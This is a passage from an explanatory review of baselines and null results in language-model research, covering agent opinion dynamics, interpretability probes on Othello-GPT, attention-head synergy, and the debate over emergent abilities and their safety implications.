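Averaging may reflect social influence, or agents might respond in the same way to any number in the prompt. Yang tests this with the coupling gain, which measures how much an agent's answer changes for each point of change in a neighbour's opinion. If raising the neighbour's opinion from 20 to 80 raises the agent's answer by 12 points, the coupling gain is 12/60, or 0.2. The gain ranged from 0.15 for Claude to 0.43 for DeepSeek and barely changed when Yang reworded the prompt.

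Yang then replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number, and the agents moved about as much. DeepSeek's coupling gain was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with the number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. Yang concludes that the coupling gain measures sensitivity to evidence rather than anything specifically social.

This null result weakens the claim that the influence is social more than the claim that the agents interact. A group whose members exchange numbers still interacts, because each agent's answer changes what the others see next. But the experiment gives no reason to think that the agents treated their neighbours as people with views, or felt any pressure to conform. The published figures cover only two models, and bare numbers leave little room for social cues. A written argument from the neighbour raised the coupling gain from 0.18 to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and lowered it from 0.43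 to 0.27 for DeepSeek. Presenting the same argument with and without attributing it to a speaker would better test whether the speaker matters.

### Influence from one neighbour and from a group

Yang found that the models that responded least to one neighbour came closest to consensus when groups of six agents discussed an issue in free text. Claude and GPT-5.5, which had the lowest coupling gains, converged to final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen stayed divided, with spreads of 59 to 76 points.

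A measure taken under matching conditions worked better. Yang showed each agent the written opinions of a whole group and recorded how far its stance moved towards them. This shift, the group pull, was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5, and at most 0.01 for the other three models. It separated the two models that converged from the three that didn't, although picking two of the five models at random would give the same result one time in ten.

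Across 16 models, including 11 with open weights, group pull had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread (p = 0.008), so stronger pull went with more agreement. (Yang's detailed results give this p-value for a rank correlation of −0.66.) Group pull is a useful but imperfect predictor, as Mixtral-8x22B stayed divided despite a strong pull. It is also very close to the outcome, since both measure how agents respond to a group's written opinions.

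Yang also asks whether influence is additive, meaning that the effects of individual neighbours add up or average out. If so, an agent that moves towards one neighbour should also move towards five neighbours who agree. When opinions were numbers, agents did move towards the group, and Claude and GPT-5.5 moved about three times as far as they did towards one neighbour. When opinions were text, the models that had responded more to one neighbour's number tended to respond less to a group. The rank correlation across 15 models was −0.48 (p = 0.07), which Yang calls suggestive rather than significant.

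Even a significant negative correlation would not have ruled out additivity, because models can weight their neighbours differently. Suppose one model has a coupling gain of 0.4 and a group of five pulls it no harder than one neighbour does, while another has a gain of 0.2 and the group pulls it three times as hard. The group pulls are 0.4 and 0.6, so the ranking reverses although both models are additive. DeepSeek's results challenge additivity more directly, because it had a coupling gain of 0.27 for one written argument but barely responded to a group's written opinions.

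### Can default societies polarise?

Yang claims that societies of agents without special instructions "cannot spontaneously polarize". In Yang's mathematical model, the gap between two communities grows only if agents move away from opinions on the other side. Yang paired strongly opinionated agents with hostile neighbours, and agents from all five models either moved towards the neighbour's opinion or kept their own.

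"Cannot" is too strong for a null result from five models on one kind of task. Yang's own free-text groups show that default agents can remain far apart, even if they don't move further apart. Models can also move away from a source they have reason to distrust. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, told a language model how often an analyst had been right and measured how the analyst's conclusion changed the model's opinion. Their learning rule predicts moves towards reliable analysts and away from unreliable ones, and the change went in the predicted direction in 94.7 percent of 550 measurements.

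Caticha and colleagues then simulated societies of 100 agents that learn by this rule and also learn whom to trust. The societies split into two hostile camps from random starting points, without any built-in prejudice. These were simple mathematical agents rather than language models, so the simulation shows only that the rule is enough to cause polarisation. It is an open question whether language models would develop such distrust during a long discussion, and Yang's test of a single hostile neighbour doesn't answer it.

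The network matters too. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduces an earlier simulation in which agents saw mainly like-minded neighbours and polarisation increased. Yang could reply that the researchers induced this by choosing whom each agent saw. But according to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), Piao and colleagues observed polarisation in networks that thousands of agents had formed themselves.

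Evidence from political debates is mixed. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that discussion within like-minded groups shifts attitudes beyond what the model's bias explains. In the fine-tuning study, even like-minded agents became more moderate as they drifted towards the model's default.

Instructions can easily keep agents' opinions from converging. Chuang and colleagues told some agents to believe only information that supported their existing beliefs. Those agents' opinions stayed about as diverse as at the start, with a final standard deviation of 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. Yang gave agents a similar instruction, and the gap between communities didn't close at all.

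### The PIMMUR principles

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) identifies instructions of this kind as one of six problems in studies that use language models to simulate human societies. The paper's September 2026 version audits 576 such studies from 350 papers.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to a summary by the researcher | 92.6% |
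| Memory | Agents carry earlier events into later rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The model can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | The study compares its results with data on people | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six principles. The unawareness principle extends the worry about memorised games to social experiments in general. Six recent models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment in 65.2 percent of cases. The figure for minimal control is less certain because language models judged the studies and disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 rated 28 percent of studies acceptable, while Gemini 3.7 rated 73 percent acceptable.

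The research team also re-ran five studies under stricter conditions. Chuang and colleagues' study was not among them.

In the fake news experiment, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Removing that instruction lowered the share of agents who believed the fake news at the end from 56 to 33 percent, so it explains much of the original result but not all.

According to balance theory, people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies. The original agents saw a full list of who liked whom, and 60.7 percent of groups of three were balanced. When agents had to infer this from conversation, the share fell to 34.4 percent. The share expected by chance depends on how one counts relationships. If each pair is randomly either friends or enemies, 62.5 percent of trios are balanced. If each agent chooses its attitudes separately and both members of a pair have to agree,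 only about 8 percent are.

In the telephone game, the original agents were told to be as accurate as possible when passing a message along a chain. Without that instruction, the message changed faster. Its path did not differ significantly from its path when agents were told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079), but this doesn't show that the two paths were the same.

**Herding.** The original agents read how many others had chosen each answer. Agents in the new version held a round-table discussion and followed the majority less often. The odds of changing an answer differed by a factor of about 1.5 between the two versions.

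**Network growth.** The original agents chose friends from a list that showed how many friends each candidate had, and a few agents became very popular. The same pattern appeared when agents had to get to know each other through conversation. But the sample was small, so the two networks could differ considerably in how unequally friendships were distributed.

The first and third re-runs are the most convincing, because they mainly removed an instruction. The changes to the balance and herding studies also made information harder to obtain. Agents can't follow the majority as reliably when they have to infer its view from a discussion, so weaker herding might mean that the original effect was an artifact, or that the agents had less information. On its own, requiring real interaction had a negligible effect on social balance. Hiding the purpose of the experiment had the largest effect, which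 supports the view that the models had been acting out a theory they recognised.

Meeting the principles doesn't remove the model's prior. Once the agents in the fake-news study no longer had to show confirmation bias, they relied more on what the model had learned in training. In nearly all simulations of false scientific claims, every agent disbelieved the claim within five rounds. Chuang and colleagues found the same drift towards accuracy, and agents that never spoke to each other might have drifted the same way.

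## Looking inside a network: when a probe finds nothing

In the opinion experiments, researchers inferred a model's prior from what its agents wrote. Researchers can also look for information directly in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from those numbers. For instance, to test whether a language model tracks grammar, a researcher records its activations for many words, trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech, and scores the probe on new sentences.

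A probe's score can mislead. A high score may mean that the probe learned the task by itself, and a low score may mean that the network stores the property in a form the probe can't decode.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They therefore compared the real task with a control task that has random answers. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly gave each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept it the same throughout, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

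The table shows their results for ELMo, an early language model. For each possible answer, a linear probe adds up the activations with fixed weights, and it picks the answer with the highest total. The other probes have a hidden layer between the activations and the answer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
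| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags, but it let the probe learn most of the random ones. A network's layers can also rank differently on accuracy and selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make individual words easier to recognise.

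One objection to control tasks is that they don't test the probe alone, since a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations reveal which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, after its own method scored 74 percent on random tags. That method would have ranked worst on selectivity among those tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested it was not the worst. Low selectivity is therefore not evidence that a network lacks a property. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it leaves open whether the probe exploited spurious features.

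Another baseline is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. An untrained network still passes along some information about its input, so this shows how well the probe can perform without anything the network learned.

Researchers still use control tasks on current language models, sometimes in a form resembling surrogate data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will work. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that position still predicts the label but nothing else about the state does. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat this control.

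### A network trained on lists of moves

Control tasks and untrained networks guard against overestimating what a network has learned. They help less when a probe finds too little, as happened with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, without a board, colours or rules, and learned to predict the next move. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

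An obvious baseline explanation is that the network memorised games. To test this, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A network trained on the remaining games still chose illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time. This rules out recall of whole games but not of shorter patterns. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

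They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board in the network did not have a simple linear form. Non-linear probes, which had a hidden layer, classified the squares almost perfectly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. With these labels, linear probes succeeded too.

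The table gives the lowest error rate across the network's layers. Nanda and colleagues report accuracy, converted here to error.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
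| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

On Li and colleagues' untrained network, the lowest error was 26.7 percent for linear probes and 25.4 percent for non-linear ones. Nanda and colleagues report an error of at least 63 percent for their untrained baseline. Always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives an error of about 38 percent, so Nanda and colleagues' baseline is probably too weak to be useful. But an error of 0.4 percent is also far below Li and colleagues' baseline.

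### Why the linear probes failed

A disc's colour depends on who owns it and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black exactly when m and t are equal, so colour is an XOR of ownership and turn.

If the activations contain ownership (m) and turn (t) but not colour itself, a linear probe can only compute a score of the form am + bt + c. To identify colour, the score has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

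| Owner (m) | Turn (t) | Colour | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black | a + b + c > 0 |
| −1 | −1 | Black | −a − b + c > 0 |
| 1 | −1 | White | a − b + c < 0 |
| −1 | 1 | White | −a + b + c < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for black gives c > 0, and adding the two for white gives c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, and more training data would not change that.

The linear probes still got most squares right because they could detect empty ones. About half the squares are empty, averaged over a game, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of each disc should be right about 75 percent of the time. This is the accuracy Nanda and colleagues measured, so the linear probes may have used almost no information about colour.

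This null result might have passed several checks for a good one. The probes had plenty of data, and their success at detecting empty squares could have served as a positive control. But detecting an empty square doesn't require combining two features, so that success doesn't show that a linear probe could have detected colour. A better positive control would use artificial activations that contain ownership and turn, which together determine colour. A linear probe for colour would have failed on those activations too.

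The non-linear probes' success was also ambiguous. Nanda speculates in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that they read ownership and turn from the activations and computed the XOR themselves. If so, the network did represent the board, but the probes performed the last step. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted something like this, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, had expected a truly non-linear representation.

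Nanda found the better labels by examining individual neurons. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, and on even-numbered moves it responded to the opposite colours. This makes sense if the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that the network represents the board, but the network may not use that representation to choose moves. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations partway through the computation until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. For boards that can't occur in a legal game, the figures were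 0.06 and 2.59.

These edits used gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments and could push a network into abnormal states. Nanda and colleagues instead added a "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer, which reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding an "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced the error from 2.73 to 0.02. Because these edits are simpler, the effect is less likely to be an artifact of the editing method.

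A smaller network can represent the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer version predicts legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe reads the board from this layer about as well as from the first layer of larger versions, but the one-layer network doesn't appear to use the board when choosing a move, while a four-layer version does.

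If a researcher edits information in one layer and the network's predictions don't change, the network may still use that information. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use unedited information from earlier ones, or may undo the edit. This is less of a concern for the one-layer network, which has no later layers.

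Othello-GPT may also use the board for only part of its work. From about move 30, it often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the full board right. Near the end of a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so simpler rules could be enough to predict them. But editing the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of predicting moves, or makes a rough prediction first and refines it using the board.

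### A world model or a collection of local rules

The probes don't show how the network computes the board. It may have learned a general procedure for updating any position, or it may combine many narrow rules that each cover a few squares. Nanda describes a neuron that seems to respond when a particular square is empty, the next one on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the current player's. This is one pattern that makes a move legal in one place on the board.

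Later work has found more such rules. In a 2024 study described by Cao, Hindupur and Ba in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics". They found a neuron that fires after a trapping move and updates the network's representation of the discs that change colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. According to Cao and colleagues, the 2025 study also found neurons for the trapping rule concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

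These findings don't rule out a world model, because many local rules could together produce an accurate representation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retests the claim on seven types of language model and argues that they learn a world model, meaning a relevant model that includes the board's layout. A collection of local rules could meet that definition. If the network only added up the outputs of separate rules, its representation of the whole board would come from pooling rather than from interaction between rules. Each rule would still combine information about several squares.

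A general procedure should treat the same board the same way however the players reached it, and it should still work after unusual moves. Cao and colleagues cite a test of this by Vafa and colleagues, who found that a network trained on championship games failed on both counts. It accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

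Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and a probe can recover the board from it almost perfectly, while the network probably relies on memorised patterns. The championship network in Li and colleagues' study was less accurate. Its top choice was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, and even non-linear probes misread at least 9.4 percent of squares. It also learned from only about 112,000 games, so a lack of data, as well as the strategic style of play, may explain its failures.

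The network trained on random games makes mistakes too. Cao and colleagues report that the probability it assigns to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01 percent, which counts only how often the network's top choice is illegal.

### Synergy between attention heads

Probes test for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, instead measure whether parts of a language model carry information jointly, without specifying what the information is about. Their procedure has four steps:

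1. The model answers prompts that range from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, generating 100 tokens for each.
2. At every token, the researchers record the length (the L2 norm) of each attention head's output vector.
3. For each pair of heads, they estimate how much synergy and redundancy persist from one token to the next.
4. They average these values for each head, rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

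In versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, the researchers found that the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers were the most redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern when they measured its experts (the specialised sub-networks it routes text through) instead of its attention heads.

To test whether the architecture alone produces this pattern, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured another model, Pythia-1B, at successive stages of training. The pattern was absent at the earliest stage and appeared gradually, which is good evidence that it depends on learning, at least in this model. But the ranks show only where synergy is high relative to redundancy, not whether the total amount of synergy increased.

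Comparing against the untrained network also can't establish that the heads interact. The measure defines redundancy by a minimum rule, which can make memory look like synergy, as in Riedl's guessing game. Training might only make the activity of middle-layer heads more persistent. Researchers could test this with surrogate data that preserve each head's memory but break the alignment between heads.

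### What happens when the heads are damaged

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then disabled heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In all four models, the change was greater than when they disabled heads in random order. To test whether performance also got worse, they added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads and gave the models maths problems. Accuracy fell more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

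The most synergistic heads clearly matter, but synergy may not be the reason. They are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole network, so the middle layers may be important for some other reason. Disabling high-synergy and low-synergy heads from the same layer would be a fairer comparison.

A training experiment has a similar limitation, and its null result is weak. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half the heads of a small maths model at a time. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half outperformed training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by about 5. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from worked solutions, they found no significant differences. They suggest that synergy helps a model generalise but not memorise.

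But they ran each condition only five times. With so few runs, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power only for differences of about two standard deviations or more. It would miss a difference of 1.4 standard deviations, the advantage over random heads under reinforcement learning, about half the time. The supervised result therefore doesn't show that the advantage disappears. A direct test of whether the advantage differs between the two kinds of training would address the claim better.

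The measure also covers only pairs of heads. Riedl and Rosas, whose paper shares an author with this one, note that the measure reflects how common pairwise synergy is rather than synergy of every order. A layer with synergy among three or more heads could therefore still look redundant. The measure also excludes the network's other large components, the multilayer perceptrons.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that recording only the length of a head's output is a simplification. Length leaves out direction, which Othello-GPT used to store the board. If a head represented "mine" and "yours" as opposite vectors of equal length, the recorded value would be the same for both.

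## Abilities that appear with model size: two simpler explanations

The best-known claim about emergence in language models concerns model size rather than interaction. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports abilities that small models lack and large ones have, and calls them emergent for that reason. The two main rebuttals rest on a baseline explanation and a null result, and some people have drawn very broad conclusions from these rebuttals.

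### Near chance, then well above it

Wei and colleagues collected test scores from several families of models and looked for tasks on which the smaller models guess and the largest do much better. Their full list has 137 such abilities, which they argue nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from small models. On MMLU, for example, models with about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On three-digit addition, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, accuracy was 1 percent with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion.

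In *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Mario Antoine Aoun objects that the graphs show model size on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 10 to 100 billion parameters looks no wider than the step from 1 to 10 billion. On an ordinary scale, the addition scores rise by about 1 point per billion parameters between the first two models and by about 0.4 points per billion between the last two, so progress slows. Aoun is right that how sharp the rise looks depends on the axis. But the definition also requires scores near chance in small models and well above chance in large ones, and changing the axis doesn't affect that.

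### Getting twenty tokens right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), propose that the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task requires an answer of L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, the probability of a perfect answer is

P = p^L

The table shows what happens with 20 tokens as p improves.

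| Probability that a token is right | Probability that all 20 are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

When researchers give credit only for exact matches, an ability seems to appear almost from nothing as models get larger, but it improves steadily when they count wrong tokens instead. Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar count, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct an answer.

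They acknowledge that errors aren't independent. In the extreme case where a model gets either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, the probability of a perfect answer is p, so it rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99 without a jump. The more errors cluster in the same answers, the smaller the jump that exact-match scoring can create.

To test whether the choice of metric explains the sudden jumps in ability, Schaeffer and colleagues had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped on the longer answers, but edit distance improved smoothly. They scored the same outputs both ways, so only the metric can explain the difference between the curves.

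The small models' scores of zero were also misleading, because they were null results from a test with low statistical power. A model that gets 70 percent of tokens right produces a perfect 20-token answer about once in 1,250 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about 92 percent of the time, and a researcher would need about 3,750 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every model in the family scored above chance.

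They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers use those metrics. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models. Where multiple-choice scores jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* counts only three tasks in this test, and notes that one of them showed no jump under the original metric either.

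Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps by changing the metric. They trained image classifiers whose accuracy rose smoothly with size, then gave credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that it produced any particular published jump. They conclude that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages, and explicitly do not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

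### Is the smooth metric measuring the ability?

A smooth curve is less informative if it measures something other than the ability in question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that a model that answers 2,724 when asked to add 4,237 and 5,487 is only one edit away from the correct answer, 9,724, although it is wrong by 7,000. Edit distance may therefore improve because a model is getting better at producing text that looks like the answer, before it can add.

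Wei and colleagues had found a similar problem with loss, which is lower when a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. On six emergent tasks, loss improved even among small models that scored near chance. This seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, but on the three multiple-choice tasks, the wrong answers also became more probable. Larger models assign fewer extremely low probabilities, so their loss can improve even if they get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially at about the same size.

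Another of Wei and colleagues' replies is weaker. They found that jumps on three tasks persisted under metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much a text overlaps with a reference answer. But Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that even these metrics can change sharply when the error rate changes only slightly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. This is a different team from the one that proposed multi-agent debate. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, rather than against model size. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and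 two Chinese datasets, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. This continuous metric also stayed at chance until the loss fell to the threshold, which the formula for long answers can't explain. However, scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping, and the Brier score had already begun to improve before the threshold.

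The result also counts against part of Wei and colleagues' claim. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss, so a smaller model can acquire the ability if it trains for long enough. Wei and colleagues had already noted that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed.

Random variation between training runs may explain other jumps. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed. Near the size where the ability appears, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size.

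Suppose failed runs score 25 percent and successful ones 70, and the probability of success is 0.2 for a small model, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. The average score rises steadily from 34 to 47.5 to 61. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64 percent chance of seeing a single jump from 25 to 70. The difference between failed and successful runs is real, and Zhao and colleagues still found it with a continuous metric, but the model size at which the jump appears depends partly on chance.

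Sun and Wang (2025) were more sceptical. According to the same survey, they studied thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, those models differed in training as well as size. If each family improves sharply but at a different size, combining them produces a gradual curve. Du and colleagues' results give a reason to expect such differences between families, because the threshold they found depends on loss, and models trained differently can reach the same loss at different sizes.

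*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all. This seems right, since that explanation fits long arithmetic answers well but fits the threshold on MMLU much less well.

### In-context learning as a baseline

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without changes to its parameters. If a prompt contains three film reviews labelled as positive or negative and a fourth without a label, the model can infer that it should label the fourth. Many of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list appeared in tests that included such examples. Large models may therefore have acquired one general skill, using examples, rather than dozens of separate abilities.

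Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (released in 2023, published in 2024). According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, they ran 22 tasks on models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. They tried to separate the effects of examples, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and instruction tuning.

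Lu and colleagues removed in-context learning by taking the examples out of the prompt. The models then did only marginally better than random guessing on all tasks except Hindu Knowledge, which relies on memory, and Nonsense Words Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language. Wei and colleagues had classed Nonsense Words Grammar as improving smoothly with size, so by their classification Hindu Knowledge was the only emergent ability that remained without the examples. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential to the emergent abilities that go beyond memory and grammar, and that instruction tuning improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

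Aoun cites the study's more than 1,000 experiments as evidence against emergent reasoning. That is about 45 experiments for each of the 22 tasks, so an unlucky prompt probably doesn't explain the result. But the experiments still cover only 22 tasks and four model families, and if all four families share a limitation, repeating the tests on them won't reveal it.

### Teaching a task or showing what it is

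Examples in a prompt may teach a model how to do a task, or they may only show it which task to do. The null result supports Lu and colleagues' baseline only if we assume that a model with the ability would display it without examples.

That assumption is doubtful for a model without instruction tuning, because its training taught it to continue text rather than to answer questions. Given "Is the following remark ironic?" and a remark, it may continue with a second remark, as if it were writing a worksheet. It would then fail the test whether or not it can recognise irony. Removing both examples and instruction tuning takes away the usual ways of getting the model to show the ability, along with a possible source of it.

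The two tasks on which models succeeded are a limited positive control. They show that the procedure can detect memorised facts and knowledge of grammar, but not that it can detect reasoning. Showing that would require a reasoning task that an untuned model is known to solve.

Shuffling the answers among the examples would help separate the two explanations. It would create a kind of surrogate data that keeps the topic and format but breaks the link between each question and its answer. If accuracy stayed high, the examples would mainly have shown the model which task to do. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, since the model might have needed the correct answers to learn the task or might have imitated the wrong ones.

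The size at which an ability appears can also depend on how researchers try to bring it out. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which instruction tuning made performance worse in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it only in much larger ones. They also cite researchers who soon afterwards got a similar benefit in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

Even if the baseline is correct, it explains Wei and colleagues' observations more than it refutes them. Their definition for these tasks depends on whether a model can do the task when given examples, and large models can. The baseline attributes many jumps to one skill that improves with size, but it doesn't explain why that skill improves. Krakauer and colleagues describe the improvement as predictable, which would weaken the claim that the abilities are surprising.

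### From 22 tasks to the fate of humanity

The University of Bath's statement on the study's publication, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), describes language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" because they can't master new skills without explicit instruction. It adds that developers can keep deploying them without safety concerns, although people may still misuse them. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author of the study who works at Bath, argued that it would be premature to regulate AI on the basis of perceived existential threats.

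Getting from the null result to that statement takes several steps, and each needs evidence that the study doesn't provide:

- **From no visible ability to no ability.** This requires the doubtful assumption that models can show what they can do without examples.
- **From four families to language models in general.** The tests covered models that existed at the time and the training methods behind them.
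- **From an isolated model to a deployed one.** People use models with instructions and examples. If a model can do something dangerous when a prompt contains three examples, anyone who can write those examples has access to the ability.
- **From predictable to safe.** An ability that everyone saw coming can still be dangerous, and a system that needs instructions may still carry them out in harmful ways.

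At the end of the same statement, Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, says more carefully that the results don't mean AI poses no threat at all, only that the evidence doesn't support the emergence of the complex thinking skills associated with particular threats. This claim is much closer to what the experiments can support, although it still depends on how well the tests could have detected such skills.

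Schaeffer also made a broader version of the metric argument in public. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, he suggests that the worry about unpredictable abilities can perhaps be set aside, and adds that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But his study compared models of different sizes and did not test any model's parts separately, so its results have no bearing on emergence from interaction.

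### What a null result can't rule out

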